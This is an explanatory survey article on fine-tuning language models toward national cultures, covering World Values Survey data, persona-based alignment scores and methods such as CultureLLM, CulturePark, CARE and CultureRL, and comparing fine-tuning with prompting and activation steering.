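# Cultural fine-tuning of large language models and the limits of cultural alignment scores

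## What are cultural fine-tuning and a cultural alignment score?

Cultural fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on data tied to a particular culture, to make its answers more like those of people from that culture. Researchers usually report its success as a single number, a cultural alignment score, which measures how closely the model's answers match those of a human reference group. This group is most often people in one country who answered the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. Researchers fine-tune models this way because the models start out closer to some cultures than to others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study in which Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with national survey data and found that all five expressed values close to those of English-speaking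 and Protestant European countries.

### How a language model gets its habits

In pre-training, developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They do this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large pre-trained model that was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that had also gone through post-training gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

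Post-training is the later stages of training that turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an already trained model. Cultural fine-tuning usually comes last and starts from a model that already follows instructions, though some experiments start from the pre-trained model instead.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with the answers a model should give and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The training objective is the same as in pre-training, except that developers mask out the prompts so that the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. SFT is by far the most common training method in cultural work, according to *CultureMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026).

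Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Unlike older methods, DPO does not require first training a separate model to score answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates several answers to one prompt and a reward function scores each of them. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward can be any numerical score, including agreement with a survey respondent.

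LoRA (low-rank adaptation) specifies which weights change, not what the model learns from, so developers can combine it with any of the other three. It freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, together called an adapter. This cuts the number of trainable weights by several orders of magnitude, and a developer can keep a separate adapter for each culture.

### The World Values Survey

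The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study and began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. A new wave follows roughly every five years. For the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, national teams drew probability samples of adults living in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, so the "Andorran" answers can include those of residents who are not Andorran citizens. Teams aimed for an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 where the population is below two million, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. Most interviews were face to face, and each team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population.

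Czolgowski and Iyasele count 93,728 respondents in 64 countries for this wave. Other papers give 66. The difference is probably due to the last update, in April 2024, which added India and Uzbekistan according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page. An eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, but the seventh is still the usual source of training and test data. A model that closely matches the seventh wave therefore reflects opinion from some years ago.

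The questions cover trust, religion, politics, work, immigration and morals, and nearly all are multiple choice. Many have ordered answers, such as rating the importance of God in one's life from 1 to 10, where 7 is nearer to 8 than to 2. Others, such as whether freedom or equality matters more, have answers with no order. This difference affects scoring because one answer can be close to another without matching it only on an ordered scale.

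Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, print one ordered item with its national result. Their prompt asks how someone from Andorra would answer the question "How interested would you say you are in politics?" The people interviewed in Andorra answered as follows:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
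| Very interested | 15.16% |
| Somewhat interested | 29.02% |
| Not very interested | 28.31% |
| Not at all interested | 27.51% |

Only 29 per cent of Andorrans gave the most common answer to this question, so a model that gave any single answer for all of them would be wrong for at least 71 per cent. Cao and colleagues therefore ask their models for the whole distribution of answers, whereas much of the earlier work asked for a single answer and compared it with the majority's.

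### From a persona prompt to a score

The evaluation in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) has a typical overall design. It uses answers to 31 WVS items from 80 real respondents in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Uruguay, China and the United States.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for every respondent, instructing the model to answer as a person of a given marital status, sex, region, country, age, education and social class. For example, the respondent might be a married 45-year-old woman from Montevideo who finished secondary school and considers herself working class. The model receives that description and a survey question, such as the one about interest in politics, and must reply with only the number of one option. The prompt also includes the goal of convincing other readers that the choice came from this persona. This wording arguably encourages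 the model to give the answer people expect from such a woman, which may differ from the one she gave. The researchers switched off random sampling, so the same prompt always produces the same choice.

The model's answer is then compared with the woman's. If she said "not very interested" and the model chose "somewhat interested", the model is one step away on a four-point scale and earns two thirds of a point under a rule called soft accuracy. This rule gives partial credit for near misses only on items whose answers are ordered. Fourteen countries, 80 respondents and 31 items make 34,720 such comparisons, and using three wordings of each item triples the number of model answers. The alignment score is the average over all of them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

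Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who compare individuals, other teams compare groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele used only the question about God. They combined country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, four age groups and three levels of education into 72 personas, then dropped the nine that matched fewer than ten real respondents. They asked each model the question 100 times per persona, with random sampling switched on, and measured how much the distribution of its answers differed from the human distribution. Cao and colleagues compare the probability that the model assigns to each option letter with the national percentages, without sampling any answers. All three procedures produce a number that people call alignment, but a model that always gives the same answer could score tolerably on Zhang and colleagues' procedure and badly on the other two.

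Persona prompts also have limits. Hu and Collier, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that traits such as age, sex and education accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective language tasks. Two women who fit the Montevideo description exactly may well disagree about politics, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them the model should simulate.

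### Why a country stands for a culture

In nearly all of this work, "culture" means "country", for practical reasons. The WVS samples country by country, so its data are already labelled by country, and a researcher who wants dozens of cultures in one experiment has few other sources. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, describe nationality and surveys as tractable ways to reach a large scale; 36 per cent of the 57 papers they reviewed used nationality as a proxy for culture. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) states that its choice of country was pragmatic and followed from the available datasets.

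*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a study of bias about social norms in GPT-4, describes country as the most common proxy for culture in the field. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes language as the most common proxy in work on multilingual systems, since every prompt has a language even when other cultural context is missing. But language is no better a proxy than country. In the same paper's example, a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who live with different health systems and beliefs about illness.

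The most obvious loss is variation within the country, by region, class, religion, ethnicity or generation. Persona prompts restore some of it, but only for characteristics that the survey recorded. Diasporas are also left out. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) draws on the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson to argue that states are political constructions, shaped by colonisation and migration, and that their borders do not enclose coherent cultures. Change over time is lost as well. Zhou and colleagues note that people keep renegotiating a culture, while benchmarks stay fixed after release.

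Czolgowski and Iyasele wanted to know whether a Polish model favours Poles, but the seventh wave has no Polish data, so they compared the model with Slovaks. They acknowledge the substitution and defend it by citing the two countries' shared Catholic and post-socialist history. The comparison still uses Slovakia as a proxy for Poland, which is itself a proxy for a culture.

Country averages still have some value. The same authors report that 52 per cent of Chinese respondents rated the importance of God at 1, the lowest value, while 39 per cent of Americans rated it at 10. A model that could not reproduce a gap that large would be missing a real difference between the two countries. But a score computed by country can only measure differences between countries or, with finer personas, between the demographic groups that a researcher chose to define.

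### Three uses with different needs

People want culturally adapted models for several purposes, and what counts as success differs between them.

One purpose is to simulate a population. Surveys are slow and expensive, and Cao and colleagues hope that an accurate simulation could speed up social science and inform policy, although they advise against relying on one today. For this purpose, a simulation needs to reproduce the spread of opinion. If every simulated Andorran were somewhat interested in politics, the simulation would be useless to a pollster, no matter how often that answer matched a real respondent's.

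An assistant advising one user, such as a woman in Andorra, needs background knowledge of her surroundings, attention to what she has said about herself, and some sense of when adaptation is welcome. It does not need to reproduce the national percentages, and it would serve her badly if it drew an opinion at random from them and attributed it to her. Zhou and colleagues stress that users differ in what adaptation they welcome: some want a system to understand their dialect but not to reply in it.

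A third purpose is judging text by local norms, as when a platform has to decide whether a post is offensive in a given country. The system must return a verdict, so applying the prevailing standard accurately may be enough, and variety for its own sake would make the verdicts inconsistent. When people dispute the norm, a moderator would also want to know how many disagree and who they are.

Chakraborty and colleagues list these needs separately among their nine cultural capabilities: predicting the distribution of survey answers, behaving in line with a culture's values, and avoiding what a culture regards as harmful. They warn that improvement in one capability does not automatically carry over to another. Researchers seldom check whether it does. Among the surveyed papers, 82 per cent of those that try to improve a system and 94 per cent of those that propose a way of evaluating systems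 target exactly one capability.

The broader goal of all three uses is cultural fidelity. A model with high fidelity reproduces a group's typical answers, the spread of answers within the group and the group's differences from others, and it behaves accordingly in real tasks. An alignment score measures part of this, and which part depends on how the researchers built the score. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by following the dominant pattern of answers while the diversity of opinion within and across cultures disappears from its output.

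## How is a model fine-tuned for a culture?

Fine-tuning a model for a culture requires a training signal that marks some answers as better than others for that culture. Seven methods from 2024 to 2026 draw this signal from four sources: survey answers, conversations written by other models, the model's own knowledge, and judgements of finished answers. The source matters more than the training technique because it limits what the model can learn about the culture.

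### Survey answers

The World Values Survey already pairs questions with answers from real people, but its few hundred questions provide very little training data. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) adds more by rewording the questions. The method is old by the standards of the field, but later teams reuse its data and compare their results with it.

The researchers picked 50 WVS questions by hand, on topics such as migration, religion and ethical norms. They defined cultures by language and chose one or two countries to represent each, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic. They treated the average answer from those countries as the correct one. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the correct answer is therefore "strongly agree" for Arabic and "disagree" for English, which the United States represents, regardless of how many respondents answered differently.

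Another of the 50 questions asks whether people agree with the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". It goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, rewrites the question in different sentence structures with the same meaning. One version speaks of making "my parents dignified", another of a goal "to bring vanity to my parents".
2. A filter turns the original and each new version into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps a version only if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for a perfect match, exceeds 0.8.
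3. A grammar tool replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with blanks, which gives a template such as "The [x] to bring [x] to my parents".
4. GPT-4 suggests synonyms for the blanks, so that "goal" may become "hope" and "vanity" may become "pride". The results pass through the filter again.

Each original question yields five templates, and each template yields two sentences, which gives 500 new questions for each culture. Each new question keeps the original's answer, even though the rewording sometimes changes the meaning. For example, the filter let through a version that changed making one's parents proud to bringing them vanity. Fifty people with a strong background in English rated 100 pairs of original and reworded questions at 4.6 out of 5 for similarity, so most rewordings are probably closer in meaning than this one.

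The training itself is ordinary SFT. In symbols, it looks for the model

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x),\, y^d)\,]$$

where $x$ is an original or reworded question, $y^d$ is the answer for culture $d$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's output $f(x)$ is from that answer. Only $y^d$ depends on the culture. The Arabic and German training sets contain the same questions with different answers.

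Li and colleagues trained nine versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one per culture, for about six dollars each. They also trained one joint model, which is given an instruction specifying the culture to answer for. They tested the models on 59 sets of texts, mostly by asking whether a text in the culture's language contained hate speech, spam or similar content. On average, the separate models scored 8.1 per cent higher than GPT-3.5, and the joint model over 4 per cent higher. More rewordings helped up to a point, but results fell on every task when the number rose from 500 to 1,000, probably because rewordings add no new opinions to the 50 original answers.

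### Generated dialogue

A survey answer such as "strongly agree" doesn't include reasons. In a second project, *CulturePark*, several of the same researchers tried to add them by having two copies of GPT-3.5 discuss each survey question in English (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024). One copy plays Lily, from an English-speaking culture, and the other plays a delegate from the target culture, such as Abdul for Arabic.

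For the question about making one's parents proud, the prompt includes the Arabic survey answer, "strongly agree", and instructs the models to keep to it. Without this instruction, the simulated Abdul gave opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents. Lily replies that she respects the wish because parents have often made sacrifices, but tries to balance family expectations with her own happiness. Further prompts ask the speakers for more reasons or related customs, because the models otherwise start to repeat themselves.

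The researchers then extract opinions about the target culture from the dialogue, for instance that Arabs count their parents' happiness as their own success. They discard opinions that are off topic or contradict the survey answer, then group similar opinions by their embeddings and keep one from each group. They started with about 4,100 seed items from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and produced about 41,000 training examples for eight cultures, which they used to train eight versions of GPT-3.5.

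They measured the effect of each step on how well the model recognised harmful content. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. In Arabic, GPT-3.5 scored 0.370. Training on the extracted opinions raised this to 0.451, discarding bad opinions raised it to 0.486, and removing near-duplicates raised it to 0.514. In Portuguese, the entire procedure added only 0.010.

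In another test, 24 people each learned about one of six cultures by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4. They then took Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which places countries on six dimensions such as individualism. Those who had used a CulturePark model came closer to the culture's published scores, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for those who had used GPT-4. They also found the conversations more satisfying, and many participants complained that GPT-4 was vague. But only two people per culture used each model, so differences between the participants could explain much of this.

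The reasons in CulturePark's data come from GPT-3.5, not survey respondents. Nobody asked the Jordanians and Iraqis who agreed with the statement whether they see their parents' happiness as their own success. An extracted opinion also describes "the Arabian" in general, which is a stronger claim than the survey result behind it.

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained models on scenes from everyday life rather than on survey questions or discussions of opinions. Their method, CLCA, uses these scenes because it follows a theory from anthropology and psychology that people acquire values by imitating others, receiving instruction and working out what others intend.

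GPT-4 adapts existing scenarios to a culture by changing the characters' names and the setting, for example from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Each character has a goal that the other cannot see. Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, then plays both characters. Its instructions describe the culture in short phrases based on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective" for China. The map is based on the WVS, so some survey information does enter the conversations.

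In one scene, a 45-year-old tourist asks a 35-year-old security guard where the toilets are in a Chinese shopping mall. The guard gives directions and then offers to escort him. A model labels every turn with the speaker's intent and, where it identifies one, a cultural reason. It labels the guard's offer as a sign of the customary respect for an older person. GPT-4 also checks whether each conversation is well written and fits the culture. The researchers generated two conversations for each of 1,056 scenarios across five countries, but only 509 conversations passed this filter, ranging from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom.

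The model is trained on two tasks. It learns to produce each character's lines, so every conversation is used twice, and to read a conversation and state the intent behind a turn. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for seven small models and tested them on 44 WVS questions per country, with persona prompts for 1,000 respondents from each. Llama 3.1 8B gave the respondent's exact answer 31.6 per cent of the time before CLCA and 39.7 per cent after. The other models changed much less, and Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 44.1 to 43.4 per cent.

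The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B help to show where its gain came from:

| Training data | Exact agreement with respondents |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% |
| Mathematics problems in the same format | 32.9% |
| Role-played talk about dishes, festivals and other cultural facts | 31.5% |
| Intent labels only | 31.2% |
| Social conversations only | 34.5% |
| Social conversations and intent labels | 39.7% |

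Extra training and cultural facts had little effect, but the social scenes had a substantial one. Adding the labels, which did not help on their own, gave another five points. Surprisingly, scenes like the one in the mall changed answers about values, and it is unclear from the results how. The scenes also may not be realistic. Liu and colleagues asked people from the five countries to check a sample. These raters accepted 79 per cent of the culture-specific intents, and some gave opposite verdicts on the same conversation.

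### The model's own knowledge

CultureLLM and CulturePark need survey answers, and CLCA needs a larger teacher model. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) tried to do without both in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method, CultureSPA, assumes that a model already contains a good deal of knowledge about many cultures but does not fully use it.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions on each of the World Values Survey's 13 topics, using examples drawn from 260 survey questions. After they removed 153 faulty questions, the model answered each remaining one 19 times, once as a person with its own values and once as a person from each of 18 countries. If it chose option 1 by default but option 3 as a person from Thailand, the question and option 3 became a training example for Thailand. If it chose the same option both times, the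 researchers left the question out for that country. This produced 62,127 examples, about 27 per cent of the answers the model gave as a person from one of the 18 countries. Many were for Kenya and other countries in Africa and Asia, and the fewest were for the United States, which suggests that the model's default answers are close to those it gives as an American.

SFT then trains the model on its own earlier answers to the same kind of prompt. The researchers use only the answers that changed when the prompt named a country, which strengthens the model's tendency to depart from its default for such prompts. To test this selection, they also trained on an equal number of answers that had not changed. Alignment with Canada, Britain and a few similar countries improved, but alignment with Asian and African countries fell. Training on a random selection of answers improved alignment with most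 countries, and training on the changed answers improved it the most.

The gains were modest. On a 0-to-100 score of how closely a model's answers match each country's majority answers, Llama 3 rose from 66.2 to 67.3 and Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company, from 61.7 to 65.6. One joint model for all 18 countries did slightly better than separate models, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite with CultureLLM. The survey questions themselves hardly mattered, since the score was practically the same with one seed question per topic instead of all 260.

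Xu and colleagues conclude that answers that change with the country are more likely to be accurate, while those that stay the same are more likely to reflect bias. The average scores support this only as a tendency. The generated questions have no human answers to check against, so if Llama 3 gives stereotyped answers about Kenyans, CultureSPA will train on them.

### Judgements and rewards

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so the remaining three methods score or compare answers that models have produced.

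In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) relied on native speakers to compile 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Many came from existing datasets, from which annotators removed general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. These datasets contained little about social norms and everyday common sense, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote more questions on those topics. For ideas, they searched social media for posts about culture shock, where people describe habits they had taken for granted at home.

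Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators gave most of the ratings. Nine other annotators rated a sample again, and their ratings agreed closely with the original ones. The training set contained 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese.

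One question was whether it is bad to give someone a red envelope containing 40 yuan. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B replied that this was not necessarily a problem. After training, it explained that the number four sounds like "death" in Chinese, so the gift might be inappropriate. The researchers tested four models on 150 other questions per culture and had GPT-4o score the answers against human-written ones, again from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for the Chinese questions.

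| Model | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 6.49 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.61 |

Guo and colleagues infer that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before training on preferences can improve it. Mistral's results fit this explanation, because its score on questions about Chinese foods, places and other cultural entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Llama's results fit it less well, since Llama started barely ahead of Mistral and gained the most. The comparison between best and worst answers did matter. When the team instead used SFT to make Qwen imitate the human-written answers, its Chinese score dropped from 7.29 to 5.40.

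*CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human raters with an automatic fact check. A generating model combines statements from existing collections of cultural knowledge into a paragraph and writes a question that the paragraph answers. One question is how the rules on wearing the hijab differ between Gaza, Iran, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The generating model writes a reference answer using the paragraph, and the model in training answers without it.

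The generating model then splits both answers into single claims. It checks whether the other answer contains, omits or contradicts each claim in the reference answer, and summarises the errors in a critique. In the SFT stage, the model in training learns to produce the reference answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. Feng and colleagues used 25,344 such examples in English and 20,140 in other languages. To catch translation errors, they translated the texts back into English and compared the meaning.

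DPO follows, with pairs that the researchers choose by a "cultural F1" score. Suppose the reference answer contains five claims and the model's answer four, three of which match. Precision, the share of the model's claims that match, is 3/4. Recall, the share of the reference claims that the model covers, is 3/5. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

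Only answers scoring below 0.7 enter the DPO data, so this one would qualify. Including pairs with higher-scoring answers made the results worse, probably because the difference between the two answers was too small to learn from. There were 16,334 pairs in all.

Feng and colleagues applied CulFiT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On their own set of 1,104 open questions, Llama's cultural F1 rose from 64.5 to 72.9 per cent, but only to 68.6 without the critiques. Qwen gained two points. On CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test by another team, Llama improved from 66.5 to 73.1 per cent. It gained even more on questions from the CANDLE collection, but CANDLE also supplied training material, so some of the test content may have appeared in the training data.

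In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the survey, but to reward answers instead of supplying them. They selected 62 WVS questions whose dominant answers differ between countries and which GPT-4o classified as relevant to values. They turned each country's dominant answer into a sentence, for example that an Iraqi strongly agrees that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and sorted these norms into eight themes, including religion, gender roles and work.

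Training uses 500 CultureLLM questions per country, with the answers removed. The model, Qwen2.5 3B, writes several answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, compares each answer with the country's norms from the closest group. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one norm and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated.

GRPO uses these rewards to train the model by comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group. If four answers receive +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25, so the evasive answer, with a reward of 0, falls below it and becomes less likely. If all four receive +1, every reward equals the average and the rewards have no effect. The method discourages evasion only when the group's average is above 0. With rewards of +1, 0, −1 and −1, the average is −0.25, and the evasive answer becomes more likely.

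CultureRL's answers were typically more decisive than those of models trained by SFT. One question was whether people who have broken off contact with their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained for Iraq answered yes and explained that family is very important in Iraqi culture. A model trained by SFT discussed the moral complexity and offered some considerations.

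Zhao and colleagues trained one model for each of nine countries and a joint model for all of them. They scored how closely the distribution of a model's answers to the WVS matched each country's, with 100 as a perfect match. Averaged over the nine countries, the original model scored 72.5, a joint SFT model 79.5 and the joint CultureRL model 82.8, so reinforcement learning added about three points to the seven gained from SFT. The norms come from the same survey as the test, which favours the method. The rewards also contain errors. When the researchers labelled 101 answers by hand against the Chinese norms, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 81 per cent.

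### What each signal can teach

The methods differ in what the model has to match and in who or what decides that it has done so.

| Method | What training rewards | Source of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | The average national answer | Survey respondents |
| CulturePark | An opinion with reasons | Respondents for the opinion, GPT-3.5 for the reasons |
| CLCA | A character's next line and the intent behind a line | Llama 3.1 70B for the lines, a model for the intents |
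| CultureSPA | The model's own answer as a person from the country | The model itself |
| CARE | The better of two answers | Native speakers |
| CulFiT | An answer with the right facts | A model working from collections of cultural knowledge |
| CultureRL | Agreement with dominant norms | Respondents for the norms, GPT-4o-mini for the verdict |

Different kinds of training data teach a model different things about a subject such as the care of elderly parents in Iraq. Survey answers can teach it that most Iraqis consider this care a duty of adult children. A realistic scene could teach it how a son should raise the subject of a nursing home with his father, which survey answers can't. CulFiT's comparison of claims is well suited to factual questions, such as whether nursing homes are common in Baghdad. When an Iraqi user asks for advice, several answers may be factually correct but differ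 in tone and tact, and the preferences of native speakers are the most useful guide for choosing among them.

Each signal also works poorly outside its proper use. CultureLLM treats the average answer as the correct one, so its data leaves out Iraqis who see no such duty. CultureRL goes further and penalizes their view, giving −1 to an answer that expresses it. Counting correct claims works only where people agree on what is correct, so it would be a poor way to judge an answer about whether the duty is fair. CultureSPA adds no new information about Iraq and can only make the model use what it has already learned.

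CARE is the only one of the seven in which people from the culture judge whole answers and the model learns from their judgments. But there are few of these raters, and Guo and colleagues left out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They wanted questions on which a culture largely agrees, or on which a good answer can describe the different views, as with the Chinese taste for stinky tofu. The close agreement between their raters is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on questions that divide a country.

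## Why did fine-tuning become the usual way to build culture-aware models?

Without instructions about culture, most language models answer questions about values much as people in northern Europe or the English-speaking world do. Fine-tuning is one of several ways to change this, though not the simplest. It became the usual method because it changes the model itself, costs little and reliably raises the alignment score. But a good prompt can achieve much of the same effect, and neither method can easily supply cultural knowledge the model lacks.

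### Where models start

The best-known evidence comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The final version, published in 2024, covers five GPT models. The researchers asked each model ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, respect for authority and abortion, and used the answers to place it on the Inglehart–Welzel map among 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed more on the traditional–secular axis. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suggest the English prompts, the mix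 of training text and the developers' values as possible explanations.

Later studies found much the same in other models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models, four of them Chinese. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten landed in its self-expression half, although changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire and compared the results with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran.

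The same default affects advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a test of three models on ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the countries' World Values Survey answers, and the gap was widest for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype of Japanese society.

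### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues asked each model to respond as an average human being born and living in a given country, and GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The prompt reduced the distance for 71 per cent of countries, and for as many as 81 per cent with other GPT models. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

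Luther and Brown found a similar failure when they prompted the eight models to answer as French people. Every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. The language of the prompt matters too. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), country prompts in English reduced the models' total distance from the United States and China by 18.7 per cent, while the same prompts in Chinese reduced it by only 4.9 per cent.

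Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four large models in more detail, using 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. Each model answered every question in four ways: in the local language with no country named, after the user had said, for example, "I am from Jordan", as if the model were from that country, and as a prediction of what someone from that country would answer.

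The researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted the gap with the prompt from the gap for the plain English question, so a positive number means the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the country's answers. The gaps for the plain English question were between 0.31 and 0.37.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
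|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | 0.012 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.038 | −0.007 | 0.018 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Model predicts the answer of someone from the country | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and closed about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. This is better than it sounds, because each model gave one answer per question, and even the best single answer would leave a gap wherever people in a population disagree. Gemini also answered only 79 per cent of the questions in this condition and refused most of the others.

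The prompts helped most with countries whose values differ sharply from the models' defaults. Answers for Jordan improved the most in three models, while those for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little. Qwen's answers for these three countries moved further from the survey results. Models adjusted well on religion but much less well on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions. This would also explain why a prompt can make answers for Finland worse, since GPT-4o's answers were already close to the survey results and naming the country moved them away.

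Better-worded prompts help to some extent. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used software to search for the prompt that brought a model closest to a country on the map. The prompts it found worked better than hand-written ones in most but not all settings.

### Examples, soft prompts and steering

A prompt can also contain examples. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) turned WVS questions into sentences with two possible answers, such as whether religion is important or unimportant. Before each one, they showed the model five similar sentences completed with the target country's majority answer. Without the examples, Llama 3 8B gave at least some answers that differed from the American majority's on 117 of 237 items. Adding the examples improved its answers on 73 per cent of those items. The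 method needs no training, but someone has to find relevant survey answers for every new question, which is harder for requests such as advice about a wedding.

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the question, where the embeddings of ordinary words would be. The vectors don't correspond to actual text, and researchers adjust them directly while leaving the model's weights alone. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) adjusted them by trial and error, because Hofstede's scores can be calculated only after a model has completed the whole questionnaire. They started with seven candidate prompts, had the model complete the questionnaire with each, and combined and altered the candidates for up to 50 rounds to bring the model's scores closer to a country's.

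The error fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country, but the researchers measured it on the same questionnaire they had used for tuning. On the WVS, which they had not used for tuning, ordinary prompts with written examples had a lower error than soft prompts in nine of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

Steering changes the model's internal activations while it is working on an answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, wrote dilemmas with two options, for example whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded the activations for each option and averaged the differences to get a direction $v$, for instance from traditional to secular. They then added this direction to the model's hidden state $h$ at selected layers:

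$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The three small models tested moved by widely different amounts. Pushing a model along one axis of the cultural map also moved it along the other. Human survey answers show a similar correlation, so this linked movement is not simply an error, but it makes it hard to match a country that is traditional on one axis and strongly self-expressive on the other.

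Soft prompts and steering also require access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not give their customers. These companies do sell fine-tuning, which CultureLLM used to train its versions of GPT-3.5.

### The case for training

Czolgowski and Iyasele make the usual argument for fine-tuning over prompting. A prompt that names a country leaves the model itself unchanged. The user has to supply it, and its effect varies unpredictably between cultures and topics. A fine-tuned model keeps its new tendencies in every conversation.

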